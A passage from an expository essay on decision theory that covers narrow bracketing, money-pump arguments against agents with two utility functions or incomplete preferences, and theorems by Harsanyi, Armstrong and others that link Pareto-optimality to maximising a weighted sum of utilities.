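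| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: gain $240 for certain | 84% |
| 1 | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| 2 | C: lose $750 for certain | 13% |
| 2 | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

Most subjects (73%) chose A and D, a combination that gives a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in both cases. When Tversky and Kahneman offered subjects a direct choice between the two combined lotteries, everyone chose the better one.

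Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, show that this happens beyond these particular gambles. They prove that a narrow bracketer, a person who makes each choice without regard to the others, will choose a dominated combination in some pair of independent two-option decisions unless she has constant absolute risk aversion. Constant absolute risk aversion means that the amount she would give up to avoid a given gamble stays the same when every payoff in the gamble rises or falls by the same sum.

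In the original gambles, B is D with $1,000 added to each outcome, so both carry the same risk. B is worth $250 on average, so a person who takes the certain $240 instead gives up $10 to avoid that risk. D loses $750 on average, so if she also chooses it over a certain loss of $750, she accepts the same risk when avoiding it would cost her nothing. Reversing both choices would leave her with the same risk and $10 more. The same construction works whenever the amount she would pay to avoid a gamble changes as its payoffs shift up or down. Rabin and Weizsäcker also show that, in a standard model where people give some weight to the combined outcome and some to each choice separately, even a very small tendency to bracket narrowly can produce a dominated result.

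This resembles the green and red example, with money and safety as the two goods. The person pays $10 for safety in one case but declines it in another where it is free, much as the foundation pays for red in the year when red is expensive.

In their laboratory experiment, Rabin and Weizsäcker replaced the original sums with real payoffs of £2.40, £10 and £7.50, and 28% of participants chose the dominated combination. The mistake cost only 10p, but about 60% made it when the payoffs were hypothetical and a hundred times larger. When the experimenters listed the four possible combinations, the figure fell to zero in the laboratory and 6% in a survey of the American public. In another of the survey's examples, however, 29% still chose a dominated combination after seeing the options combined, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they don't understand why.

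They estimate that people make about 89% of such decisions with narrow brackets, but the estimate assumes that everyone has the same preferences about risk. Their design also can't show that a particular person brackets narrowly, since many participants chose combinations that fit either way of deciding. Ellis and Freeman (2024) addressed this in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* by having each subject divide budgets in several linked decisions about investments, payments to other people, or shopping for fictitious goods with values set by the experimenters. They could then test whether each person's choices were consistent with narrow bracketing or with broad bracketing, which means treating the linked decisions as one. They found that 40–43% of subjects were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing. After adjusting for how much behaviour each model allows, they classified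 74% of subjects as narrow bracketers, 13% as broad bracketers and 6% as something in between. The 74% includes many subjects who didn't fit any model exactly but whose choices were judged to fit narrow bracketing best.

In *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021) found a similar effect without gambling. They paid online workers to decode sequences of letters and asked how much extra pay they would need to do 30 sequences instead of 15. Some workers saw the total work and total pay for each option. Others were shown the first 15 as a requirement and chose whether to do 15 more, although the totals were identical. In one scenario, the first group wanted an extra $2.88 on average, and the second wanted only $2.07. Workers in the second group seem to have thought too little about how tired they would be after the required work.

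Fallucchi and Kaufmann also prove that separate evaluation is harmless for every possible set of choices only if preferences are additive, meaning that the value of two bundles together is always the sum of their separate values. For example, a worker who would do one more task for one more dollar, however many she had already done, would make the same choices whether they were presented separately or together.

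## Can an outsider exploit such an agent?

A foundation that plans badly may get less for its money. Critics of splitting also make the stronger claim that an outsider could take the money through a series of offers that the agent accepts. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of a new professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The professor starts with A and pays the dean $20 each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. The professor ends up with the original contract and $60 less. Philosophers call such a sequence a *money pump*. More generally, an agent is *exploitable* if a series of offers, each acceptable when made, can leave it with a *dominated* result, one that is worse than an available alternative by every standard the agent accepts.

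Whether an outsider can exploit an agent with two utility functions depends on how the agent's two sides share control. Such an agent may lose money to a trader, miss gains it could have had, or behave in a way that no single utility function would recommend. These are separate criticisms, and some can apply to an agent when others don't.

### Taking turns

An agent is easiest to exploit when its two sides take turns deciding. Suppose an agent has room for one painting. U1 prefers painting A and U2 prefers painting B. The U1 side decides on odd days and the U2 side on even days, and a dealer will swap one painting for the other at any time for £1. The agent starts with B, so the U1 side pays to swap it for A on day 1, the U2 side pays to get B back on day 2, and the swaps continue daily. After 30 days the agent has paid the dealer £30 and has the painting it started with.

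Whether foresight prevents this depends on what the sides care about. If they care only about which painting the agent has at the end, the U1 side can see that the U2 side will decide on day 30, so it has no reason to pay for A. But suppose each side values a day with its favourite painting at £3 and counts each pound the agent spends as a £1 loss. A swap costs £1, plus another £1 when the other side reverses it the next day. The total is less than £3, so both sides keep paying even though they know what will happen. Over the 30 days, each side gets £45 of enjoyment and loses £30, so it ends £15 ahead. If the agent had kept B for 15 days and then A for 15 days, it would have paid for only one swap, and each side would have ended £44 ahead.

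An agent with one fixed ranking of the paintings would pay for at most one swap. But neither side has strange preferences. A couple who took turns controlling a thermostat could waste money in the same way. The fault is that control alternates without any agreement about how to use it. In Gustafsson's money pumps, by contrast, the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, and the loss is supposed to show that those preferences are irrational. (Some kinds of discounting can also make one person's preferences reverse as time passes.)

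### A broker between two budgets

Even when the two sides have separate budgets and don't hand control back and forth, an outsider can sell them a trade they failed to make themselves. In the earlier two-year example, a dollar yields 3 units of green or 1 of red in year 1, and the reverse in year 2. Giving each side $50 a year produces 200 units of each, instead of the 300 of each they could get by swapping budgets so that green spends everything in year 1 and red in year 2.

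A broker offers green $20 in year 1 in return for its $50 in year 2, and offers red $20 in year 2 in return for its $50 in year 1. Green gives up 50 units to gain 60, and so does red, so both accept. The broker needs no money of its own. In year 1 it takes red's $50, passes $20 to green and keeps $30, and in year 2 it does the same with green's $50. Each side ends up with 210 units, and the agent has paid $60 for a trade its two sides could have made for free. The broker could charge more, because each side gains from any payment above $16.67.

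Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in the LessWrong post *Why Not Subagents?*, make the same point about markets. Most economists deny that a real market behaves as though it maximises a single utility function. Wentworth and Lorell argue that if these economists are right, traders are leaving gains unclaimed, and a third party could earn a share by arranging contracts between them. They challenge the economists to explain why they haven't already become rich by doing this. They expect most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to ordinary people, and marketing them.

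The broker's clients lose less than the owner of the paintings. Both sides do better than they would without the broker, though worse than they would with a free transfer. The fee might be worth paying for two strangers who can't trust each other to repay, but not for a single agent who controls both budgets.

If neither side's spending affects the other, a trader who knows no more than the two sides do can't lower either side's prospects below what it could expect alone, because each side accepts only offers that improve its own prospects. This no longer holds when the sides work against each other. In Ord's gun-control example, Rebecca and Christopher plan to give $1,000 each to opposing campaigns. If they were two sides of one agent, an advertising firm could sell $1,000 of advertisements to each. Each purchase would make sense given the other, but the advertisements would cancel out and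 the firm would keep the agent's $2,000.

### When both sides must agree

The sides could instead control everything jointly, so that the agent makes a change only when neither side objects. Consider three options, with the U1 value first and the U2 value second:

- A+ = (3, 1)
- A = (2, 0)
- B = (0, 3)

U1 and U2 both rank A+ above A. But U1 ranks B below both A and A+, and U2 ranks it above them, so the agent as a whole has no preference between B and either of the others. Its preferences are *incomplete*, meaning they leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good.

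In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) explains how to tell an unranked pair from an equal one. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Likewise, improving A to A+ does not make the agent prefer it to B.

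If the agent treated B as equal to both A and A+, it would have to treat A and A+ as equal too, which contradicts its preference for A+. Leaving B unranked avoids the contradiction. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, study arguments that infer incompleteness from cases like the egg and the album. They conclude that such cases need not make rational choice impossible and are arguably a problem only if the person's ranking is complete.

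Incompleteness can still leave an agent worse off when a trader makes offers in sequence. Suppose the agent has A+, worth (3, 1), and is willing to swap any option for one that it doesn't rank lower. A trader offers B for A+, and later A, worth (2, 0), for B. The agent doesn't rank B below A+ or A below B, so it may accept both offers. It then has A, which is worse than A+ on both utility functions. The trader can now offer B again, followed by something slightly worse than A.

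This is a poor way to make money, because the agent doesn't have to accept either offer. If it tosses a coin each time, it has a one in four chance of ending with A and the same chance of stopping at B, in which case the trader has exchanged B for A+ and may not have gained anything. Gustafsson calls a money pump *non-forcing* if the agent's preferences allow every step but don't require them all, and considers such pumps implausible as exploitation schemes.

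### Rules for unranked options

The simplest protection is for the agent to keep what it has unless both utility functions rank the alternative higher, a rule the economist Michael Mandler has defended. An agent that follows this rule would refuse to swap A+ for B. Every swap it makes raises both utilities, so no trader can lead it from A+ to A.

However, this rule can make the agent miss gains. Suppose it has A and can get A+ only by first swapping A for B and then B for A+. The U1 side vetoes the first swap because it lowers U1 from 2 to 0. No trader has taken anything from the agent, but it is left with a dominated result, since both sides prefer A+ to A.

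Thornley instead proposes a rule that relies on memory, under which an agent never chooses an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A+ for B may keep B, but it must refuse A. The agent loses nothing by obeying the rule here, because it doesn't prefer A to B.

Thornley argues that the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that these are transitive and that the agent knows which offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose it turned down A+ and now has to choose between X and Y. If it ranked both below A+, it would have foreseen this and kept A+, so at least one of them, say X, is not worse than A+. The rule could force a choice the agent dislikes only if Y were worse than A+ but better than X. By transitivity, X would then be worse than A+ too, which is a contradiction. If the agent didn't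 know which offers were coming, Thornley blames any loss on its ignorance rather than its preferences.

The rule also has to prevent the missed gain. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley suggests what he calls the Caprice Rule, after a similar rule that the philosopher Brian Weatherson proposed for agents with several probability functions. Before trading, the agent considers every available sequence of trades. It excludes any sequence whose result is worse than another's on at least one utility function and no better on the rest, then chooses freely among those that remain. If it has A and can reach A+ through B, it won't stay at A. It will swap A for B, then either stop there or go on to A+.

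Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more general results for a similar rule. He distinguishes a weaker kind of safety, in which an agent's preferences never force it into a sure loss, from a stronger kind, in which the agent also never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. When there is no uncertainty, an agent with incomplete preferences can achieve the weaker kind without looking ahead, so long as its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. For the stronger kind, Petersen has the agent choose among the plans that are acceptable now, excluding any that is worse than a plan it could have chosen earlier. He shows that this works under certainty and, if the agent predicts its own later choices, under uncertainty as well.

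Uncertainty does produce some odd preferences. The agent prefers a fair coin toss that gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) to a sure (1, 1), because the toss has an expected value of 2 for each side. Yet it doesn't prefer either possible result to (1, 1), since each leaves one side worse off. This violates *Negative Dominance*, the principle that if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that an agent whose preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options can't satisfy both this principle and the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

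A trader could try to profit from the coin toss. The agent willingly exchanges (1, 1) for the toss, and afterwards the trader offers (0.9, 0.9) for whatever it won. The agent doesn't rank (0.9, 0.9) below either prize, so without a memory rule it might accept and end up with less than it started with, however the coin landed. Thornley's rule prevents this because the agent has already turned down (1, 1).

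### Gustafsson's forcing money pump

Gustafsson accepts that the sequence from A+ to B to A doesn't force the agent to lose anything. He therefore constructs one that does, given his assumptions about rational choice. Suppose the agent has A+, worth (3, 1), and knows that a trader will make the following offers, stopping as soon as it accepts one:

1. Swap A+ for (2.9, 0.9), which amounts to paying a small fee.
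2. Swap A+ for (2.8, 0.8), a larger fee.
3. Swap A+ for B, worth (0, 3).
4. Swap A+ for a slightly worse version of B, worth (−0.1, 2.9).

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps A+, but it might not refuse them all. At the last offer, it has no preference between A+ and the worse version of B, so it might choose either. At the third offer, accepting gives it B, while refusing might leave it with the worse version of B and can't lead to anything it prefers to B. Gustafsson argues that taking a risk with no possible benefit would be irrational, so the agent should accept B.

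At the second offer, the agent therefore chooses between (2.8, 0.8) and B. These are unranked, so it might choose either. At the first offer, accepting gives (2.9, 0.9), while refusing leads to either (2.8, 0.8), which is worse, or B, which is not better. Accepting is again the precautionary choice, so the agent pays the fee even though it could have kept A+ for free.

Gustafsson makes an assumption he calls Decision-Tree Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. This rules out the natural response that the agent should just refuse four times. At the fourth offer, B is no longer available, and the agent's earlier refusal of it is a sunk cost. Thornley's rule violates the assumption because it forbids the worse version of B once the agent has refused B itself.

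Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain it will break any tie at the fourth offer in favour of A+, and so seems to have no reason for caution. He replies that if a tie-breaking rule made it irrational to choose the worse version of B, Separability would be false. So the agent can't answer the argument by being confident in its own plans unless it also rejects Separability.

The argument also assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could keep for free, and that preferences are irrational if they would force you to act irrationally in some possible situation, however unlikely. Because of the second assumption, Gustafsson doesn't have to show that traders of this kind exist, but the argument is also of little use to a donor who wants to know how much money splitting is likely to cost.

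For an agent with two utility functions, remembering past options seems better than paying the fee, since keeping A+ scores higher on both functions. Honouring an ordinary sunk cost, by contrast, usually makes things worse by the agent's own standards. However, the agent needs a reliable record of what it has turned down. If a foundation's staff change every few years and nobody writes down the rejected grants, their successors could accept something that both sides rank below one of those grants. A foundation that used a weighted sum would only have to remember the weights.

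### Contracts between the sides

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent whose sides can each veto a change would want to change itself into one with complete preferences. In their example, the two of them have to share a pizza. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni to mushroom. They receive random offers to exchange their pizza, and either can veto an exchange. Wentworth vetoes the change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes the change from anchovy to pepperoni. Together, those two exchanges would take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer, so they could gain by agreeing in advance to give up the two vetoes.

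Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy correspond to A, A+ and B. Suppose the agent will get only one offer, with a one in four chance that it has A and is offered B, and a three in four chance that it has B and is offered A+. The sides can make an agreement before they know which offer will come.

| Agreement | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A+ | Expected U1 | Expected U2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
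| Keep both vetoes | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Give up both vetoes | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| U1 side gives up its veto, U2 side does so with probability 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 2.5 |

Giving up both vetoes is bad for the U2 side, because the agent would swap B for A+ much more often than it swapped A for B. To correct for this, the U2 side gives up its veto only a third of the time under the agreement in the last row. The chance of B stays at three in four, and all of the chance of getting A becomes a chance of getting A+, so both sides gain. A single utility function that gives U1 a weight of 2 and U2 a weight of 3 could justify the same choices, because B and A+ both score 9 under it, while A scores 4.

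The general argument works the same way. If an agent prefers A+ to A but ranks neither against B, it can allow the swap from A to B with some probability and the swap from B to A+ with another. Raising the first probability makes B more likely and raising the second makes it less likely, so the two can be set to leave the chance of B unchanged while moving probability from A to A+. Wentworth and Lorell show that if no three options fit this pattern, the options fall into groups, with no preferences inside a group and a consistent order between groups. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function. They infer that an agent that avoids dominated results must end up maximising utility.

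Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive sketch rather than a rigorous proof and mention several gaps. The sides may disagree about which offers are likely, and then they might not find probabilities that both accept. Oddly, the sides also plan ahead when they make the contract but ignore future offers when they trade.

Thornley objects that the argument covers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, in which each side vetoes any immediate loss. An agent that can see a path from A through B to A+ and follows the Caprice Rule already avoids staying at A, so a contract would not help it. An agent that can't see the path doesn't know that it is missing anything. Thornley compares it to a person who doesn't buy a lottery ticket that turns out to win, and says that such a loss gives the agent no reason to change its preferences.

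A far-sighted designer might still give complete preferences to an agent that can't look ahead. Thornley calls this a "cool result" but points out that it depends on which offers the designer expects. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, the agent can get A+ only by first choosing B over A. In the other, it can get an improved version of B only by first choosing A over B. If it chooses A with probability p, its chance of a dominated result is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is always 0.5, so committing it to A or to B would not help. If the first situation has probability 0.6, committing the agent to B lowers the chance to 0.4, but looking ahead would lower it to zero.

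In the example with the table, the agent gets only one offer, so looking ahead along a path of trades isn't enough. It has to compare complete policies before it knows what the offer will be. If it applies the Caprice Rule to policies, it will reject the policy of keeping both vetoes, since the agreement in the last row is better for both sides. Thornley's objection therefore refutes the claim that only a contract can produce the gain. But it doesn't settle whether an agent that chooses its whole policy this way still behaves differently from one with a single utility function.

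### Can one utility function describe the agent?

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley disputes the claim, often made in discussions of AI, that according to certain theorems an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. If this were true, and advanced AI systems avoided such strategies, we could expect all of them to act as expected-utility maximisers. Thornley examined the theorems cited for the claim and found that none of them supports it.

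The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the best known of these results, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy two further axioms, independence and continuity. It doesn't involve traders or dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does link undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose probabilities are inconsistent can be led into a set of losing bets, but they restrict only beliefs. Money-pump arguments do address preferences, but they need substantive assumptions such as Separability. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so an agent that rejects his argument for completeness can resist those as well.

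An agent whose behavior fits no single utility function therefore does not necessarily lose money. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that orthodox decision theory treats people with incomplete preferences as irrational and gives them no advice, even though such preferences are found throughout ordinary life. They argue for revising the theory so that it applies to these people too.

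An observer who assumes that an agent's preferences are complete can also misread the agent. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider an AI system that learns a person's preferences from her choices. If the system makes her choose between options that she can't compare, she may choose at random and reverse her choice the next time. The system would then infer that she is less than fully rational, even though she reversed her choice only because it didn't let her leave the options unranked.

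A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* suspected that Petersen's agent has incomplete preferences only when it starts, and that it then somehow picks one of the acceptable plans and behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that the choice doesn't reveal a preference. If the agent picks B from A, A+ and B, it might pick A+ the next time it faces the same options, which an agent that strictly preferred B would never do. He also proved that repeated choices don't gradually complete the agent's preferences if no new options appear. If unforeseen options do appear, some completion is possible, but the number of mutually incomparable options limits it.

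The commenter cared more about what the agent would actually do than about which other plans it would have accepted. Their disagreement matters less for an agent that makes many separate decisions, since an observer can see it choose differently on different occasions. But an agent that selects one policy for its whole life makes that selection only once. If its policy is Pareto-optimal and it could randomise between policies, then its choices also maximise some weighted sum of U1 and U2, even if it never thought about weights.

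## Why does Bayesian rationality lead to one weighted sum?

The objector in the 2011 LessWrong thread claimed that a third utility function, U3, must govern any agent that avoids waste, and that U3 must be a linear combination of U1 and U2. Two theorems bear on this claim. John Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the agent as a whole already has a U3 and proves that U3 is a weighted sum of U1 and U2. A theorem that Stuart Armstrong posted on LessWrong derives the weighted sum from the absence of waste, without assuming a U3.

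### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi, an economist, proved his theorem in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). He was writing about society, so his U1 and U2 belonged to different people and his U3 expressed a judgment about what was best for the group. The mathematics is the same when U1 and U2 are two sides of one agent. The theorem has three premises:

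- Each side ranks lotteries by the expected value of its own utility function.
- The agent as a whole ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function U3.
- Whenever both sides are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent as a whole. This condition is called *Pareto Indifference*.

It follows that U3 = w1·U1 + w2·U2 + b for some constants w1, w2 and b. The constant b does not affect any choice.

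Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this with an example in which two people divide some fruit. Alice's £20 can replace the fruit. A £20 meal gives her expected utilities of (1, 0), with U1 listed first. Donating the whole £20 to the charity gives (0, 7.2), and spending £10 on each gives (0.7, 3.6). A fourth possibility is that she loses the money and stays in, which gives (0, 0). If U3 assigns 0 to losing the money, m to the meal and d to the donation, what must it assign to spending £10 on each?

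| Lottery | Expected U1 | Expected U2 | Expected U3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% spend £10 on each, 50% lose the money | 0.35 | 1.8 | half of U3 for £10 on each |
| 35% meal, 25% gift, 40% lose the money | 0.35 | 1.8 | 0.35m + 0.25d |

Both sides are indifferent between the two lotteries, so by Pareto Indifference the whole is indifferent too. The two entries in the last column must therefore be equal, so spending £10 on each has a U3 of 0.7m + 0.5d. If we write w1 for m and w2 for d/7.2, this is 0.7·w1 + 3.6·w2, the weighted sum of what the plan gives each side. With m = 6 and d = 7.2 it comes to 7.8, as it did when Alice first compared her options.

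The example includes a chance of losing the money to keep the probabilities from adding up to more than 100%. A 70% chance of the meal and a 50% chance of the gift would match the £10 plan on both functions, but they total 120%. Halving every probability brings that total down to 60%.

The general proof doesn't require special outcomes. By Pareto Indifference, a lottery's expected U3 depends only on its expected U1 and expected U2, so we can picture it as a height above each point of the feasible set. Because all three values are expectations, a coin toss between two lotteries is halfway between them in both position and height. Other mixtures lie proportionally between them, so the height changes at a constant rate along any straight line. The surface is therefore a plane, so U3 = w1·U1 + w2·U2 + b.

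Dropping either of the last two premises allows other rules. For example, the whole could score each option by multiplying its two expected utilities. This satisfies Pareto Indifference, since the score depends only on the two expectations. But the meal and the gift each score 0, while a coin toss between them scores 0.5 × 3.6 = 1.8. An agent that maximises expected utility never ranks a lottery above both of its prizes, so an agent using this rule isn't maximising expected utility.

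Suppose instead that the whole multiplies U1 by U2 in each outcome and maximises the expected product. This agent does maximise expected utility, but it values the upper lottery in the table at 0.5 × 0.7 × 3.6 = 1.26 and the lower one at 0, because no outcome of the lower lottery includes both a meal and protected children. It therefore prefers the upper lottery even though both sides are indifferent between the two, which violates Pareto Indifference.

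The same issue arises in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof, which compares two coin tosses. In the first, Ann and Bob either both get a fruit they like or both get a coconut. In the second, the toss decides which of them gets the fruit and which gets the coconut. Each person has the same prospects in both cases, so the theorem treats the two as equally good. Someone who cares whether Ann and Bob do well together will object to this step, and some people object to it on grounds of fairness.

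### The signs of the weights

Pareto Indifference doesn't require the weights to be positive. An agent with U3 = −U1 − U2 is indifferent whenever both sides are, but it prefers outcomes that are worse for both. The theorem needs a stronger condition to rule this out. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi used Pareto Indifference in his main text and suggested a stronger condition in a footnote.

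*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) links each Pareto condition to the sign of the weights. *Semistrong Pareto* says that if both sides find x at least as good as y, the whole must too, which makes the weights non-negative. *Strong Pareto* adds that if one of the sides also strictly prefers x, the whole must strictly prefer it, which makes the weights positive. In Alice's example, having the meal is better for U1 than losing the money and makes no difference to U2. Under Semistrong Pareto the whole can't rank the meal lower, so w1 is at least 0. Under Strong Pareto it must rank the meal higher, so w1 is above 0.

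Nascimento proves that the conclusion holds approximately for an agent that comes close to satisfying these conditions. If, whenever both sides consider one option at least as good as another, the whole agent ranks the first no more than ε below the second, then its utility function is within ε/2 of a weighted sum with non-negative weights.

In a variation on one of his examples, two sides disagree completely about outcome A, which one likes and the other dislikes, and both are indifferent between outcomes B and C. The whole assigns 0 to A, 0.9 to B and 1 to C. It violates Pareto Indifference by preferring C to B, but only by 0.1. A weighted sum has to treat B and C alike, and the closest one assigns 0 to A and 0.95 to both B and C, so it is off by at most 0.05. If the whole instead assigned 0 to B, even the closest weighted sum would be off by 0.5, which is no better than assigning 0.5 to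 every outcome.

### How much Harsanyi's theorem assumes

In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), Harsanyi argued that the Bayesian postulates are "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions". He thought that expected-utility maximisation needed only two principles besides the basic axioms of probability. Under probabilistic equivalence, lotteries that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities are equally good, whatever device decides the result. Under the sure-thing principle, if two options lead to the same result in some event, that event should not affect how you rank them. In *Bayesian Decision Theory, Rule Utilitarianism, And Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (1979), he argued that the Bayesian criterion and Pareto optimality together lead inescapably to a utilitarian theory of morality.

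Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss the objection that the utility numbers may not measure well-being, which the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection to that last step. An agent that only wants to combine U1 and U2 can ignore this objection because it already accepts the two functions as its standards, whatever they measure.

Other theorists have weakened the premises. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, prove aggregation theorems that are compatible with rejecting all the main expected-utility axioms. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) extends the approach to infinite populations. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber derive an expected sum of utilities largely from dominance principles, such as the principle that a policy is better if its result is better in every possible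 state of the world. According to the literature review in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), Danan, Gajdos and Tallon studied aggregation when the preferences being combined are incomplete.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the agent as a whole has a utility function, and this is the premise that matters most in the dispute about splitting. An agent that gives each of two utility functions its own budget may have no overall ranking of lotteries, and the theorem gives it no reason to acquire one.

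### Deriving the weights from the absence of waste

Nisan Stiennon, who wrote *A fungibility theorem*, raises a similar complaint about the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. He imagines a child who would rather be an astronaut than a mermaid, a dinosaur than an astronaut, and a mermaid than a dinosaur. Following any utility function would require the child to make at least one choice that the child doesn't want to make. The theorem gives the child no reason to adopt a utility function, let alone any particular one.

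Stiennon therefore restates a theorem from Armstrong's earlier post, *If you don't know the name of the game...*, which applies even to an agent with no rule for trading off its several utility functions. The agent only has to want more of each one when the others are unchanged, and be able to choose between policies at random. If its policy is Pareto-optimal, then that policy maximises a weighted sum of the functions, with non-negative weights.

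Suppose an agent with two sides has four possible plans.

| Plan | U1 | U2 | Score with weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for U1 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Everything for U2 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Separate plans | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Joint plan | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With any weights that add up to 1, the separate plans score 5 and the joint plan scores 7, so (5, 5) never maximises the weighted sum. Without the joint plan, (5, 5) would be Pareto-optimal and would maximise the sum with equal weights, tied with the two extreme plans. An agent can therefore split its resources and still act on a weighted sum, provided that no available plan is better for both utility functions.

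The agent can also randomise. A coin toss between the joint plan and giving everything to U1 has expected utilities of (8.5, 3.5), and other probabilities give the other points on the line between (7, 7) and (10, 0). The feasible set is therefore *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Critch and Russell assume that the agent makes any such random choice at the start and follows the chosen policy from then on.

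### The separating line

The proof starts from any Pareto-optimal point P on a graph with U1 on the horizontal axis and U2 on the vertical axis. Moving from P to a feasible point further right raises U1, so it must lower U2, because P is Pareto-optimal. The *loss rate* of this move is the amount of U2 lost per unit of U1 gained. Moving from P to a feasible point further left lowers U1 and may raise U2. The *gain rate* of this move is the amount of U2 gained per unit of U1 lost.

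No return can be higher than any cost. Suppose the agent could move left at a return of 2 and right at a cost of 1. It could then randomise between the two destinations, with probabilities that keep its expected U1 the same as at P. For each unit of U1 it expected to lose by moving left and regain by moving right, it would expect to gain 2 units of U2 and lose 1. The lottery would be a Pareto improvement on P, which is impossible because P is Pareto-optimal.

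There must then be a number t, not below zero, that is at least as high as every return and no higher than any cost. Draw a line through P that falls by t units of U2 for each unit of U1. Feasible points to the right lie on or below the line because reaching them costs at least t per unit. Feasible points to the left lie on or below it because they return at most t per unit. Points directly above P are not feasible at all. The line therefore separates the feasible set from everything better than P for both sides, and P maximises t·U1 + U2. (If P already has the highest possible U1, there may be no such number. The line is then vertical, and the weights are 1 for U1 and 0 for U2.)

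Moving from the joint plan's (7, 7) to (10, 0) gains 3 units of U1 and loses 7 of U2, while moving to (0, 10) gains 3 units of U2 and loses 7 of U1. So t can be anything from 3/7 to 7/3. If the weights have to add up to 1, the weight on U1 is between 0.3 and 0.7.

So far, the agent maximises a weighted sum of two expected utilities. If both expectations use the same probabilities, this is the same as maximising the expectation of a single function, t·U1 + U2. This doesn't follow if the probabilities differ.

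The proof also depends on randomisation. Suppose an agent that can't toss coins has only the options (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None of these is a Pareto improvement on another, so (4, 4) is Pareto-optimal. But it doesn't maximise any weighted sum, because with weights that add up to 1 it scores 4 and one of the other options scores at least 5. If the agent can toss a coin between the other two, it gets an expected (5, 5), so (4, 4) is no longer Pareto-optimal.

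Critch and Russell state the theorem in both directions, so that maximising a weighted sum also guarantees Pareto-optimality. This holds when both weights are positive, because any Pareto improvement would raise the sum. But if U2 has zero weight, an agent could choose (10, 0) over (10, 2) and still maximise the sum, so it also needs a tie-breaking rule.

### Related theorems

Stiennon points out that the proof is basically the same as those of two older results. One is the complete class theorem in statistics, which replaces the two sides with two possible states of the world. Each policy then has one result in each state, and a policy that no other policy dominates maximises a weighted sum of these results. The same line sets the weights, but here they act as the probabilities a statistician assigns to the states rather than as how much an agent cares about each side.

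By the second welfare theorem in economics, under certain assumptions including convexity, people trading in a competitive market will reach any given Pareto-optimal allocation of goods if they start with the right distribution of wealth. The slope of the separating line then gives the relative prices. For an agent with two utility functions, t is likewise a price, the number of units of U2 the agent should be willing to give up for one more unit of U1. In Stiennon's example, an hour of your time should be worth a certain number of dollars to you.

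### What the theorem recommends to an agent that splits

Stiennon concludes that an agent whose policy is not Pareto-optimal can get more of some things it values, without getting less of any others, by switching to maximising a weighted sum. This is true of some weights but not all. An agent at (5, 5) that adopts equal weights will move to (7, 7), and both sides will gain. If it gives U1 a weight of 0.8, it will move to (10, 0), which leaves the U2 side with nothing. The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use, so the agent needs another way to choose them.

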